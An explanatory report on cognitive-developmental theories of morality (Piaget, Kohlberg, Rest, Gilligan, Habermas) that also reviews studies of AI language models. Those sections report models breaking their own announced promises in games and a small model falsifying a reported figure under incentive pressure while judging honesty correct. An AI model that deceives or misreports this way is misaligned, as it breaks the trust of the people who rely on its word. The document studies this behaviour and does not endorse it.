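# Does cognitive development predict ethical competence? Evidence from children, adults and AI systems

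## What does the claim say, and what would test it?

Cognitive-developmental theories of morality hold that moral judgment grows out of the same development as logical thought and the ability to take other people's perspectives. The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget proposed the idea in the 1930s, the American psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg turned it into a theory of six stages, and the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas incorporated it into his ethics. On this view, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Development* describes it, children work out morality by trial and error with other people rather than maturing into it on a biological timetable, and because only certain ways of thinking work in social life, most children arrive at similar ones in a similar order. If better thinking brings better morality in people, it might also do so in AI models, which can now solve hard problems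 and discuss ethics fluently.

AI language models whose moral reasoning is graded as advanced don't always do what they say they will. In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models six moral dilemmas, including one about a broken promise, and had other models grade the answers on Kohlberg's scale. Every model averaged Stage 5 or higher. People at that level argue from general principles, and by the paper's figures only about a fifth of adults reach it. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also tested two of those models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B, in games where each player publicly announces a move and then picks one in private. Claude Sonnet 4.5 departed from its announced move in 56.6% of scenarios and Llama 3.3 70B in 58.9%.

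A fair defence of the models is that the experimenters wrote the announcements and the prompt told each model to maximise its payout, so the games may be closer to poker than to a promise between friends. But *When Agents Lie*, a follow-up by largely the same team (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), let models write their own announcements, and models still broke their word. Claude Opus 4.6 kept its word every time in one game and broke it 61.9% of the time in another.

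In *Promises on the go*, Kanngiesser, Serko and Woike (2023) gave students at a German cafeteria four euros in exchange for a promise to pay back at least half. Breaking the promise carried no foreseeable penalty, yet 63% kept it, while only 22% returned money in a control group that had promised nothing. Promising made students more likely to return money, but more than a third still broke their promise. We can't tell from the payments how well those students could have explained why promises bind, though explaining this takes no special training. One participant in another study, *Most People Keep Their Word Rather Than Their Money*, called mutual agreements "the basis of social contracts" and gave that as the reason for paying.

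### What the words mean

Cognitive development is change over time in how a learning system thinks. A learning system is anything that acquires its abilities through experience or training. In this report, that means a person or an AI model. General cognitive capacity is ability at a single point in time that applies to many kinds of problems. Psychologists estimate it with intelligence tests, and AI researchers use broad sets of test problems.

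A child can develop cognitively while her intelligence quotient (IQ) stays the same. IQ compares a child with others of the same age, so a girl may score 100 at both six and sixteen, although at sixteen she can follow arguments that would have meant nothing to her at six. The historical review *Intelligence and Moral Development* (2025) acknowledges that psychologists disagree about what intelligence is. One narrow usage it discusses, from the psychologist Keith Stanovich, reserves the word for whatever mental abilities intelligence tests measure. This report needs roughly that sense, which has the advantage of leaving morality out of the definition.

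"Moral development" is an even looser term. Some researchers use it to mean reasoning, others behaviour, and others feeling, so a finding that intelligence correlates with "morality" is almost useless until we know which of these they measured.

In 1983 the American psychologist James Rest divided moral functioning into four components. From here on, "ethical competence" means all four together. The other experiment by Kanngiesser and colleagues illustrates them. The researchers gave students a stamp, and the students promised to use it to mail back a postcard anonymously within a week; 54% did. A student might have failed to send the card for four different reasons, one for each component. She may not have realized that anyone was relying on it, which is a failure of moral sensitivity (noticing a moral issue and the people it affects). She may have decided that a promise to a stranger isn't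 binding, in which case the fault, if there is one, lies in her moral judgment (deciding what is right and giving reasons). She may have believed the promise was binding but wanted the stamp more, in which case the problem is her moral motivation (giving moral reasons priority over other aims). Or she may have fully intended to send the card but never done it, which is a failure of moral conduct (carrying out what one has decided).

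The labels for the four components vary. Narvaez (2009), in *Assessing Ethical Skills*, uses "focus" for motivation and "action" for conduct, while Bebeau (2008), in *Promoting Ethical Development and Professionalism*, uses "reasoning" and "implementation". Most importantly for testing, Bebeau, who taught ethics to dentists, adds that a deficiency in any one of the four components can cause the failure, and that an onlooker sees only the failure.

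*The independence of James Rest's components of morality* (2013) tested whether the four components are separate or reflect one underlying goodness, using the records of 385 dental students and a different measure for each component. The correlations ran from −.08 to .34, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one, so a student's score on one component was a poor guide to the others. Some of that weakness could come from the instruments, since the original scoring of the sensitivity test was too inconsistent to use (the researchers rescored a random 120 portfolios), and professional students tend to get similar scores on tests like these. A study of Chinese nursing students, *Psychometric validation of the Chinese version of the ethical decision-making competence scale*, found a much higher correlation of .726 between motivation and action, but both scores came from a single instrument,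 which tends to push correlations up. It is safer to assume that the components overlap somewhat and that none can substitute for another. Sun and Schwitzgebel (2025), in *The Prospects and Challenges of Measuring a Person's Overall Moral Goodness*, argue that a measure of overall goodness would be hard to build even for people.

The same division works on AI models if "motivation" means only which consideration wins when two conflict, with no claim about feelings. For *Principled Under Pressure*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) had two other AI models, Claude and GPT, write scenarios in which the model under test plays a person under pressure. In one scenario, Dana, a hospital administrator, must report the average emergency-room wait. The true figure is 38 minutes, but a figure below 30 would earn a bonus that pays for three jobs, including hers. When asked which option Dana should choose, a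 small open model named OLMo-3-7B-Instruct consistently picked the honest entry. When it played Dana, it entered 29 minutes in 20 of 32 runs. With the bonus and the threatened jobs removed from the story, it no longer falsified the figure in most runs. The model judged correctly but acted on the incentive instead, which points to a failure of motivation.

Part of the gap between the model's judgments and its actions may come from how much it could reason before answering. It could reason in writing before it judged, but had to act by replying with a single letter. When the experimenter let it think about the stakes before acting, it cheated less across the scenarios.

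Models in the game experiments seem to break promises for more than one reason. In the one-shot games, Shi and colleagues had a model read the explanations that accompanied 20,428 broken announcements. For most of the nine models, the explanations mainly showed little or no recognition that a promise was at stake. That looks like poor sensitivity, but the prompt asked only for brief reasoning, so a model may have noticed the promise without mentioning it. In the repeated games, by contrast, they found that wherever promise-breaking was most frequent, the model had already planned privately to announce one move and play another in more than 90% of cases, which means it had noticed the announcement.

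### Four versions of the claim

"Cognitive development predicts ethical competence" can mean at least four things, and the evidence against one of them may leave the others untouched.

| Version | What it asserts | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation | Systems with more cognitive capacity tend to have more ethical competence | No association, or a negative one, in a large and varied sample with good measures of both |
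| Necessity | No system reaches a given level of ethical competence without a given level of capacity | A clear case of the competence without the capacity |
| Sufficiency | Every system above a given level of capacity has the competence | A clear case of the capacity without the competence |
| Causation | Raising a system's capacity, while nothing else changes, raises its ethical competence | An intervention that raises capacity and leaves ethical competence where it was |

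Capacity can correlate with ethical competence without being necessary or sufficient for it. Suppose that, in a group of 100 people, half have high capacity and half have low capacity, and that 40 of the high group and 20 of the low group are ethically competent. The correlation is about .41, which psychologists would consider respectable. But capacity isn't necessary here, because 20 people in the low group are competent, and it isn't sufficient, because 10 people in the high group are not. A brilliant fraudster is a counterexample only to sufficiency. He doesn't refute a correlation, and he doesn't refute necessity because capacity could be required for ethical competence and still be found in people who lack that competence. The orthogonality thesis, which claims that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, also denies sufficiency.

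The necessity claim has the opposite weakness, because it is too easy to protect from counterexamples. If a child of modest abilities is reliably honest and kind, a defender of the claim can reply that this is habit and not ethical competence. That reply has some merit, and Bebeau likewise separates people who act within the norms of their profession from people who have also reflected on those norms. But if the definition of competence includes giving good reasons, and good reasons take thought, then the claim is true by definition and uninformative. To be worth testing, it has to name a particular cognitive ability and a particular moral one, with a separate measure for each, before the data come in.

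Parents, teachers and AI developers would most like to know whether cognitive development causes ethical competence, and this version of the claim is the hardest to establish. Schooling raises test scores, but it also puts children among other children and teaches them rules, so a moral gain after more schooling could come from any of these. The influence could also run the other way, if arguing about what is fair makes children better at thinking. And cognitive development might be necessary for a kind of moral reasoning without causing it, since someone could gain the capacity for that reasoning and never use it.

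All four versions of the claim need to be stated separately for each of Rest's components. Capacity might be necessary for judgment but irrelevant to motivation, and combining the two in one measure would produce a weak relation to "morality" that is true of neither.

### How an AI model gets its abilities

A language model is a mathematical function whose output depends on a very large number of adjustable numerical values, called parameters. In pretraining, a program has the model predict each next word or word fragment in an enormous body of text, and adjusts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have improved the predictions. The text includes novels, court rulings, philosophy and arguments about who behaved badly, so the model learns from a great deal of moral discussion before anyone tries to teach it right from wrong. Pretraining produces a base model, which continues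 text but does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions.

Model scale is the size of a model, usually measured by its number of parameters. The models that Kasat and colleagues grouped by size ranged from 8 billion to 671 billion parameters. Researchers often use scale as a proxy for capacity because larger models with more training data have generally been more capable. The proxy is rough, since a well-trained small model can outperform a badly trained large one.

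Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Much of it is alignment training, which rewards the model for answers that people approve of (reinforcement learning from human feedback) or that fit a set of written principles (Anthropic's Constitutional AI is the best-known example). Kasat and colleagues suspect that if raters like answers that invoke human rights and universal principles, training will, as a side effect, teach the model to produce such answers, whether or not it teaches anything else.

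A benchmark is a fixed set of problems with a rule for scoring the answers. Broad benchmarks do for models roughly what intelligence tests do for people. However, the benchmark questions, or close copies of them, may have been in a model's pretraining text, a problem that intelligence tests mostly don't have.

### Three kinds of comparison

Researchers test the link between cognitive capacity and ethical competence by comparing the same person at different ages, different people of the same age, or different AI models. Writers often use results from one kind of comparison to support claims about another, but the results do not transfer.

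Following one person over time keeps family and genes constant, but nearly everything about a child increases between four and fourteen, so even foot size correlates with vocabulary. Studies of adults have the same problem on a smaller scale. Bebeau reports research on American military cadets in which 84% of those entering the academy were still preoccupied mainly with their own needs and wants, compared with 37% of those about to graduate. It was unclear whether the academy had caused this large change, because the cadets had also grown older and had spent those years away from home and in close company.

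Comparing people of the same age removes that problem, but those with greater cognitive ability may also differ from the rest in upbringing, schooling and money. The comparison can also miss a real link. Suppose that understanding fairness requires some mental ability that nearly every child has by seven. That ability will predict understanding very well across ages three to ten, but it will predict nothing among ten-year-olds, because they all have it. A null result among ten-year-olds would therefore not be evidence against Piaget, and a strong result across childhood doesn't give us reason to expect the cleverest ten-year-old to be the fairest.

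Comparisons between AI models have the weaknesses of both and some of their own. Developers usually train large and small models separately, often on different data and with different alignment training. In the one-shot games of Shi and colleagues, the smaller of two models from Alibaba's Qwen3 family broke 29.4% of its announcements and the larger one broke 56.6%. The two may differ in much besides size, so we can't safely conclude that size caused the gap. Good moral reasons are also different evidence when they come from a model. A ten-year-old who argues from universal principles has probably worked some of the argument out, whereas a model has been trained on thousands of such arguments.

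Testing saved copies of a model from successive points in its training is the closest equivalent to watching it develop. Reblitz-Richardson did this for the post-training of OLMo-3 and found that the gap between moral judgment and action was already present after the first stage and changed little afterwards. His most useful comparison is between two models that Meta and the Allen Institute for AI post-trained separately from the same Llama 3.1 base model. Meta's version acted against its own moral judgment under pressure, but the test detected no such gap in the institute's version, Tulu 3. The two models have the same number of parameters and the same pretraining data, so a study that ranked models by scale would have ranked them equally.

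## Why did Piaget and Kohlberg expect moral judgment to follow cognitive development?

The idea goes back to Piaget's *The Moral Judgment of the Child* (1932), which opens with a study of marbles. Boys in Geneva and Neuchâtel played the game by elaborate rules learned from older boys, so Piaget could study how children think about rules that adults had little to do with. He gave a boy some marbles, claimed to have forgotten how to play, and asked the boy to teach him. Then he asked the boy to invent a new rule and say whether it was fair and whether the other boys would accept it. He also asked whether people had always played the way they do now.

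Boys of five or six told Piaget that nobody could change the rules of marbles, which had come down from their fathers or from God, but they constantly broke those rules without noticing. By 11 or 12, boys knew the rules in detail, followed them, and thought the players could change them if everyone agreed. MoralEdK12's *Moral Development and Education* quotes two boys who illustrate this change. Ben, who was ten, treated the rules as fixed commands and rejected a made-up rule because it was "outside of the rules". Vua, who was thirteen, considered what the rules were for and thought a made-up rule was just as fair as the usual one, since the marbles were far enough apart to keep the game equally difficult.

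To see whether the same change occurs outside games, Piaget told children pairs of stories and asked which child was naughtier. In the best-known pair, John opens a door, not knowing that a tray of fifteen cups is behind it, and breaks them all. Henry breaks one cup while climbing up to take some jam from a cupboard when his mother is out. Younger children tended to blame John because he broke more cups, while older children tended to blame Henry because of what he was trying to do. Children gave both kinds of answer until about the age of ten, and sometimes the same child gave both, but judging by the damage became rarer with age.

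The stories separate intention from damage less cleanly than they seem to, because Henry didn't mean to break anything either. A six-year-old who understands that John did nothing wrong may still find fifteen broken cups hard to overlook. The answers show which consideration a child gives more weight, but a child could understand intentions well before giving them more weight than damage.

Children's ideas about lying changed in a similar way. Younger children told Piaget that a lie is a "naughty word", and some counted an innocent mistake as a lie because it was false. Older children called a false statement a lie only if the speaker meant to deceive.

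Piaget called the early outlook heteronomous, meaning that the child takes right and wrong from someone else's authority. He called the later one autonomous, meaning that the child can assess a rule and accept it for a reason. He used "moral realism" for the early habit of treating moral rules as existing by themselves, whatever anyone intended. He was more cautious about the sequence than many later summaries suggest. He wrote that the processes behind the two moralities broadly follow one another without "constituting definite stages", and he thought that adults keep something of both.

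### Piaget's two causes

Piaget thought children move to autonomy because they become less egocentric and cooperate with equals. He used "egocentric" to describe children who fail to separate their own point of view from other people's, or what is in their mind from the world outside it, whether or not they are selfish. For example, a young child may think that a dream floats in front of her eyes and that the sun is called "sun" because that name belongs to it.

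Piaget thought that until about seven or eight, children don't separate moral laws from physical ones. They say that the sun "is not allowed" to walk about at night, and they see having a bath before bed as the same kind of fact as pebbles sinking. To them, breaking a rule is a little like tripping, where you fall whatever you intended. This is the cognitive half of his explanation. A child who can't hold two viewpoints at once can't give much weight to what John was thinking when he opened the door.

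The other half is social. A small child gets her most important rules from adults, who rarely explain them and whom she can't argue with. Piaget called the resulting attitude unilateral respect, and he thought it made egocentrism worse, since adults' orders look even more like laws of nature. In a game of marbles with other children, nobody can simply command, so each player has to find out what the others want and offer them something they'll accept. Piaget wrote that "cooperation alone can shake the child out of its initial state" of egocentrism. In its summary of *Le jugement moral chez l'enfant*, the Centre Jean Piaget also says that social cooperation frees the child from egocentrism, and it contrasts the mutual respect of peers with the one-sided respect that comes with coercion.

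Piaget thought that arguing with equals improved both intellectual and moral thinking, not that a child first becomes cleverer and then, as a result, fairer. To illustrate the intellectual side, he used verbalism, the habit of feeling that one has understood a sentence or proverb without understanding many of its words. A child left alone is content with a vague overall impression. Discussion makes her analyse it, while a teacher who lectures with authority tends to leave the habit in place. On this account, a bright child who spent her days only with commanding adults should lag morally and, to some extent, intellectually.

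Piaget's evidence for the social cause is much weaker than his evidence that children's answers change. He admitted that systematic research on how parents behave was lacking, and he drew on novels, Edmund Gosse's memoir *Father and Son*, and his own observations of families on Sunday evening trains. There he saw parents give one contradictory order after another and wait to catch their children misbehaving. He didn't compare children who had many playmates with children who had few. Nearly all children gain reasoning power and time with peers during the same years, so we can't tell from his interviews how much each contributes.

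The French sociologist Émile Durkheim offered a rival account, in which children become moral by growing attached to a group and respecting its rules and authority. Piaget agreed that rules reach children from outside, but he thought absorbing them was not enough, because a child who has only absorbed a rule can't say when it is unfair. He wanted schools to let pupils work out common rules for themselves. Snarey and Samuelson (2014) describe how Kohlberg later combined discussion and collaboration among peers, as Piaget favored, with the moral influence of a community, as Durkheim did. Kohlberg's "just community" schools put rules to a meeting where teachers and students had an equal voice.

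### From stages of thought to stages of morality

The theory of cognitive stages that made Piaget famous took its full form after the book on morality. He divided mental growth into four stages:

- In the sensorimotor stage, infants know the world by acting on it.
- In the preoperational stage, from about two to seven, children use words and images but are easily misled by appearances, and think that a tall glass holds more water than the wide one it was poured from.
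- In the stage of concrete operations, from about seven to eleven, they can undo the pouring in their heads and see that the amount is the same, but they reason best about things they can see or handle.
- In the stage of formal operations, from about eleven, they can reason about hypothetical cases and abstract relations, for instance by listing everything that might affect a pendulum's swing and testing one factor at a time.

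Calling these "stages" is a stronger claim than saying that children improve. According to *Cognitive Theorists*, a textbook chapter, Piaget meant that children go through them in a fixed order without skipping any, and that each stage transforms the one before it and incorporates the earlier ones.

Kohlberg applied these requirements to morality. *Theories of Development* (Crain, 1985) explains why Kohlberg expected to find more than Piaget had. The moral changes Piaget described come mainly between 10 and 12, just as formal operations begin, but formal operations go on developing until at least 16. If moral thinking depends on logic, it should also keep developing through adolescence. For his 1958 dissertation at the University of Chicago, Kohlberg interviewed a core sample of 72 boys aged 10, 13 and 16 and used their answers to work out the stages in the table. He grouped the stages into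 preconventional (Stages 1 and 2), conventional (Stages 3 and 4) and postconventional (Stages 5 and 6) levels. The table's logic column follows the scheme he set out in the early 1970s, and its perspective-taking column follows MoralEdK12's description of the levels.

| Moral stage | What makes an act right | Stage of logic it requires | Perspective-taking it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Obedience | It obeys authority and avoids punishment | Concrete operations, early | Little beyond one's own viewpoint |
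| 2. Exchange | It serves one's interests, or is a fair swap | Concrete operations, complete | Seeing that other people have interests of their own, which may conflict with one's own |
| 3. Good relationships | It is what a good friend, son or wife would do | Formal operations, beginning | Taking the viewpoint of a family or local community |
| 4. Law and order | It keeps the laws and duties that hold society together | Formal operations, established | Taking the viewpoint of society as a whole |
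| 5. Social contract | It respects rights, and laws that people could freely agree to | Formal operations, complete | Stepping outside one's society to ask what its laws are for |
| 6. Universal principles | It follows principles of justice that hold for everyone | The same as Stage 5 | Taking the place of each person affected in turn |

Kohlberg called each requirement necessary but not sufficient. *Kohlberg's Theory of Moral Reasoning* quotes him as saying that a person's logical stage "puts a certain ceiling on" the moral stage he can reach. The typical Stage 4 question is "What if everyone broke the law whenever they had a good reason?" Answering it means imagining a society that doesn't exist and working out what would follow. That requires formal operations, so a child limited to concrete operations can't do it. But an adolescent who solves the pendulum problem may never think of asking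 that question about the law, and even if she does, she may not have learned to see a dispute from the viewpoint of anyone outside her group of friends.

Kohlberg thought that perspective-taking required logic, and that moral judgment required both. He also thought that people need practice through real responsibility and real disagreement. In his view, this explained why so many people stop below the moral stage that their logic and perspective-taking would allow. He wrote in 1976 that over half of older adolescents and adults were capable of full formal reasoning, but that only about a tenth of these used postconventional reasoning. Czyżowska (2013), in *O związkach między rozwojem poznawczym i rozumowaniem moralnym* ("On the links between cognitive development and moral reasoning"), identifies the underlying assumption as structural parallelism, the idea that different areas of thinking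 develop as one whole.

If logical stage sets a ceiling on moral stage, many people should have advanced logic and modest moral reasoning, but nobody should have the reverse. This can be tested, and later researchers looked for exceptions. The prediction depends on how logical stages are matched to moral stages, however, and theorists have matched them differently. In the table printed in *Society and the Highest Stages of Moral Development*, formal operations take a person only to the transition between moral Stages 3 and 4. Stage 5 requires a further kind of thinking called "metasystematic", which develops at age 20 at the earliest. Someone with full formal operations but no Stage 5 reasoning is therefore below the ceiling in Kohlberg's scheme but has reached it in this one.

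### The Heinz dilemma at three levels

Kohlberg's best-known story is about a man named Heinz, whose wife is dying of cancer. A druggist in their town has discovered a drug that might save her, and he charges $2,000 for a dose, ten times what it costs him to make. Heinz can borrow only about half the price. The druggist refuses to sell it for less or let him pay later, so Heinz breaks into the shop and steals the drug. Kohlberg asked whether Heinz should have done that.

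At the preconventional level, the answer depends on what happens to Heinz. A boy at Stage 1 might say that Heinz shouldn't steal because he'll go to prison. A boy at Stage 2 might say that Heinz should steal if he wants his wife around to look after him, or that the druggist was trying to cheat him and deserved it.

At the conventional level, the speaker has adopted other people's expectations. At Stage 3 he might say that no decent husband would stand by while his wife died. At Stage 4 he might sympathise with Heinz but still oppose the theft, because no one's property would be safe if everybody with a good reason broke into shops. Or he might say that Heinz should take the drug, pay the druggist back and accept his punishment.

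A postconventional speaker asks what property law is for. She might argue that people accept such laws because they protect everyone's interests, and that a law fails at this purpose when it lets someone die for the sake of a profit. She might add that the right to life comes before the right to property, because a person has to be alive to use property. She would say the same if the dying person were a stranger.

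Kohlberg scored these reasons, not the verdict. Otherwise, the interviewer's own opinion about theft would decide who counts as advanced. At the first two levels, it is easy to write a good argument for either verdict, but it is difficult to construct a postconventional argument for letting the wife die, so a scorer at that level may end up rewarding the verdict after all.

### Why later was supposed to mean better

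Kohlberg held that each stage is more adequate than the one before it, in that it can settle conflicts the earlier one couldn't. Stage 3 reasoning works within a family, but it can't settle a conflict between loyalty to a friend and fairness to a stranger. Stage 4 reasoning settles that conflict by appeal to common laws, but people can't easily explain what is wrong with laws that permit slavery until they reach stage 5.

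Kohlberg's main test of adequacy was reversibility, a term he took from Piaget. In Piaget's theory, a child's thinking about the glasses of water is reversible when she can mentally pour the water back. In Kohlberg's, a moral solution is reversible if you would still accept it after changing places with each of the other people involved, which he compared to musical chairs. If the druggist imagines himself as the dying woman, he could hardly still insist that his profit matters more than her life. If she imagines herself as the druggist, she can still defend her claim to the drug. So only the solution that favours her is reversible. This test is the most plainly cognitive part of Kohlberg's theory, because it requires taking the perspective of everyone involved.

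According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many philosophers resented a psychologist's claim that data favoured Kant, who thought that we should act only on principles we could will for everyone, over the utilitarians, who judge actions by the welfare they produce. Kohlberg also chose a provocative title, *From Is to Ought: How to Commit the Naturalistic Fallacy and Get Away with It in the Study of Moral Development*. The naturalistic fallacy, in his loose sense, is deriving a claim about what is good from a claim about what is the case. For example, a stage of moral judgment isn't more adequate just because it develops later, any more than grey hair is better than brown because it appears later in life.

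Kohlberg could reply that he argued separately, on philosophical grounds, that reversible solutions are better, and offered the order in which people reach them as supporting evidence. That position is respectable, but it depends mostly on the philosophical argument, which a utilitarian can reject while accepting every fact about the order. Even Habermas, who built on the stages, disagreed with Kohlberg's conception of Stage 6.

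A more modest claim is that people recognise later stages as more sophisticated. Boom, Brugman and van der Heijden (2001), in *Hierarchical Structure of Moral Stages Assessed by a Sorting Task*, asked 553 Dutch university students and 196 Russian high school students to sort statements typical of each stage by how morally sophisticated they were. The rankings supported the order Kohlberg's theory predicts. This counts against the suspicion that only Kohlberg's scorers could see the hierarchy. But all the participants were students, and a student may rank an argument highly because it resembles what teachers praise.

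### The interview and the twenty-year study

Kohlberg measured people's moral stage with the Moral Judgment Interview. In its final version, an interviewer presents three dilemmas and keeps asking why. If a boy says that Heinz should steal the drug because he loves his wife, the interviewer asks whether Heinz should steal it if he doesn't love her, and then whether he should steal it for a stranger. A trained scorer compares each reason with model answers in a long manual and assigns it to a stage. The scorer can then give the whole interview a stage or calculate a weighted average of the stages. Someone who gives 60% of their reasons at Stage 3 and 40% at Stage 4 scores 3 × 60 + 4 × 40 = 340, on a scale from 100 to 500.

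In the interview, people get credit only for reasons they can produce and defend. This makes understanding hard to fake, but it also means the interview may underrate people who understand more than they can say.

Kohlberg and his colleagues used it to follow 58 of the boys for twenty years, interviewing them again every three or four years. Anne Colby, Kohlberg and two colleagues published the full results in 1983. Nobody skipped a stage. The boys moved up slowly, and only about one in twenty comparisons between successive interviews showed a move down, which the team attributed to measurement error. As adults, they reasoned mostly at Stages 3 and 4. Fewer than one in five reached Stage 5, even in part, and those who did were well-educated adults. Nobody reached Stage 6 under the revised scoring, and MoralEdK12 still calls that stage a "theoretical endpoint".

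This strongly supports an ordered sequence up to Stage 4, but the evidence for Stage 5 is sparser and weaker. The project's earlier history is also a reason for some caution. In Kohlberg's first look at the follow-up interviews, some boys who had reasoned at a high stage in high school seemed to have dropped back in college to a relativism that looked like Stage 2. He first treated this as regression, and later as a transition between Stages 4 and 5. His team then rewrote the stage descriptions and scoring rules. They developed the new manual on a handful of cases from the same sample and scored the remaining interviews without knowing whose they were. The blind scoring is a real safeguard, but the researchers had already seen what kind of anomaly the new rules needed to remove. The sample was also narrow, since every participant was male and from the Chicago area.

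### Scoring a ranking instead of an interview

Interviews take a long time to conduct and score, so in the 1970s James Rest, who proposed the four components of morality described in Section 1, devised a questionnaire. *Alchemy and Beyond* (Rest, Thoma and colleagues, 1997) reports that Kohlberg supported the project but found it very funny, and compared getting moral development scores from a multiple-choice test to turning lead into gold.

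The Defining Issues Test (DIT) has six dilemmas, including the Heinz story. After each, the respondent reads 12 questions someone might consider when deciding what to do, rates the importance of each, and ranks the top four. For Heinz, the questions might include whether the community's laws should be upheld and what values should govern how people treat each other. The questions represent different stages, except for a few that sound impressive but mean nothing, which are included to catch people who choose whatever sounds lofty.

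The usual score, the P-score, measures how much importance a respondent gives to "principled" questions, those written for Stages 5 and 6. A principled question earns 4 points if the respondent ranks it first, 3 if second, 2 if third and 1 if fourth, while other questions earn nothing. Suppose that, for the Heinz story, you rank principled questions first and third. You earn 4 + 2 = 6 of the 10 available points. With six stories there are 60 points in all, so the formula is:

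**P = 100 × (points for principled questions across all six stories) ÷ 60**

If your totals for the six stories are 6, 4, 3, 0, 7 and 4, you have 24 points and a P-score of 40. The highest possible score is 95, because not every story has four principled questions. In Rest's early samples, junior high school students averaged a little over 20 and doctoral students in moral philosophy and political science about 65.

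Rest and colleagues thought that people use several kinds of reasoning at once, and that development means using the higher ones more and the lower ones less. A P-score therefore measures how much weight a person gives to postconventional considerations, rather than placing them at a stage. A person with a P-score of 40 gives these considerations 40% of the available weight. This account is looser than Kohlberg's sequence of stages, and it fits the idea of a ceiling less well because it has no clear point at which a new kind of moral reasoning begins.

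The P-score also doesn't reflect how people rate the low-stage questions. When Rest and colleagues re-examined a professional ethics course for dental students, they noticed that the students had come to give more priority to principled questions and had also become readier to dismiss simplistic ones. A newer score, N2, therefore adds a second part to something close to the P-score: the average rating of Stage 5 and 6 questions minus that of Stage 2 and 3 questions, divided by the spread of the respondent's ratings. Across four studies of ethics teaching with 502 students in all, the change from before to after the teaching was clearer on N2 than on the P-score. The *t* statistic, which measures how far a change stands out from chance variation, was 13.94 for N2 and 11.20 for the P-score.

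Rest and colleagues said openly that they had kept the P score since the 1970s because it better showed the trends their theory predicted. They settled on N2 after testing dozens of alternatives on the same set of well-known studies. This is a sensible way to choose a measure if the theory is right. But it makes the DIT's expected trends with age and education weaker evidence for the theory than the same trends would be from a measure chosen on other grounds.

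Researchers disagree about whether the DIT's questions fall into the right order. In *Stage Structure in Objective Moral Judgment*, Hofmann, Miller and Epstein repeated an earlier study that had found the stage order in DIT answers. They tested 234 people in three age groups, with a more representative group of adults than the original, and found no clear evidence of the ordering. The DIT can still separate people who favour principled considerations from people who don't, but it is less convincing as evidence that moral judgment develops through six stages. Respondents also only have to recognise good reasons, not produce them, so they can get credit for arguments they might never have thought of.

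### Did Kohlberg mistake one kind of person for everyone?

Carol Gilligan, who had worked with Kohlberg at Harvard, thought the problem began with his all-male sample. In *In a Different Voice* (1982), she argued that many women approach moral problems through care and responsibility for particular people, and that Kohlberg's scheme ranks this thinking at Stage 3, below more detached reasoning about rights. Her best-known example compares two eleven-year-olds, Jake and Amy. Jake treats the Heinz dilemma as a calculation and concludes that Heinz should steal the drug because a life is worth more than money. Amy looks for an alternative to stealing. She says that if Heinz went to prison, his wife might get sick again with nobody to help her, so he and the druggist should talk it over. Amy's answer scores lower than Jake's on Kohlberg's scale.

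Women mostly don't score lower than men, as they would if the scoring penalised them. Lawrence Walker's 1984 review of studies that used Kohlberg's interview found no significant sex difference in the large majority of its 108 samples. Where men did score higher, they often had more education or better jobs. In 1986, Stephen Thoma found that women scored slightly higher than men on the DIT. *A longitudinal study of moral and ego development in young adults* (1984) also found that women scored higher, but the difference disappeared once the researchers took verbal ability into account. Moral judgment scores may therefore partly reflect how well someone handles words.

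The replies answer Gilligan's claim about women better than her claim about morality. When Sara Jaffee and Janet Hyde pooled the research in 2000, they found that women leaned slightly towards care and men slightly towards justice, with much overlap. So there is no separate female morality of the kind some readers took from the book. But a test can treat men and women equally and still miss part of moral judgment in both. Kohlberg came to accept that his stages describe reasoning about justice, so a high score is evidence about one part of moral judgment, not about whether a person would notice that a friend needs help.

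Critics from anthropology made a similar complaint about culture. Richard Shweder, among others, argued that the top stages describe Western liberalism and that Kohlberg had mistaken it for the endpoint of human thought. Kohlberg's own definition of Stage 5, which *Stages of Moral Development According to Kohlberg* reproduces, gives this criticism some support, because he called the stage the "official" morality of the American government and Constitution.

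In 1985, John Snarey reviewed 45 studies from 27 countries. Stages 1 to 4 appeared widely and in the expected order, but Stage 5 was rare everywhere and missing from all the traditional village and tribal societies in the review. In 2007, John Gibbs and colleagues reviewed 75 studies from 23 countries, mostly using a different measure, and also found support for the early part of the sequence.

Defenders of the theory can explain the missing Stage 5 without calling anyone less intelligent. People who settle disputes face to face, among neighbours who share most of their values, have little use for a theory of which laws strangers could agree to. Such a theory is much more useful to someone who lives among competing legal systems and has spent years at university. This explanation is consistent with cognitive development setting an upper limit on moral judgment, since people can stop below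 that limit if they have no need to go further. It also means that the highest scores depend on schooling and institutions as well as on the ability to think.

Snarey offered an explanation less favourable to Kohlberg. Some of the people who scored below Stage 5 seemed to him to be reasoning from principles that the scoring manual didn't recognise. Members of Israeli kibbutzim, for example, argued that the community should control a drug that people need to stay alive, so that no druggist could withhold it. They were questioning property law by asking what it is for, as Stage 5 requires, but they appealed to solidarity, whereas Kohlberg's model answers appeal to individual rights.

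## What did Habermas add to the argument?

Kohlberg held that his six stages follow one another for logical reasons, but his evidence mostly showed that people reach them in that order. Jürgen Habermas (1929–2026) tried to supply the missing argument. In *Moral Development and Ego Identity*, a 1974 lecture published in 1976, he set out to derive the stages from what children must learn to deal with other people. He returned to the problem in the title essay of *Moral Consciousness and Communicative Action* (Habermas, 1990), which first appeared in German in 1983. By then he had his own moral theory, discourse ethics, which he thought Kohlberg's psychology supported. It holds that a norm is valid only if everyone it affects could accept it in a free discussion.

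Habermas placed what he called interactive competence between logical thought and moral judgment. This is the ability to deal with other people, including arguing about what they may expect of one another. It depends on logic but differs from it, since a girl may be very good at the pendulum problem and still have little idea what her friends expect of her.

### Making know-how explicit

Habermas used the term "reconstructive science" for work that describes what people already know how to do. Blunden (2003) quotes him on its aim, which is to make explicit the rules that a competent speaker must master. For example, English speakers say "a big red ball" and not "a red big ball", though few of them could state the rule. A linguist who works out the rule tests it against the phrases they accept and reject. Habermas counted Piaget's and Kohlberg's theories as reconstructions too, and he thought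 that moral know-how could be treated in the same way. Anyone who can make a promise knows that "I promise to come, but don't count on it" is strange, even if she has never asked herself what a promise is.

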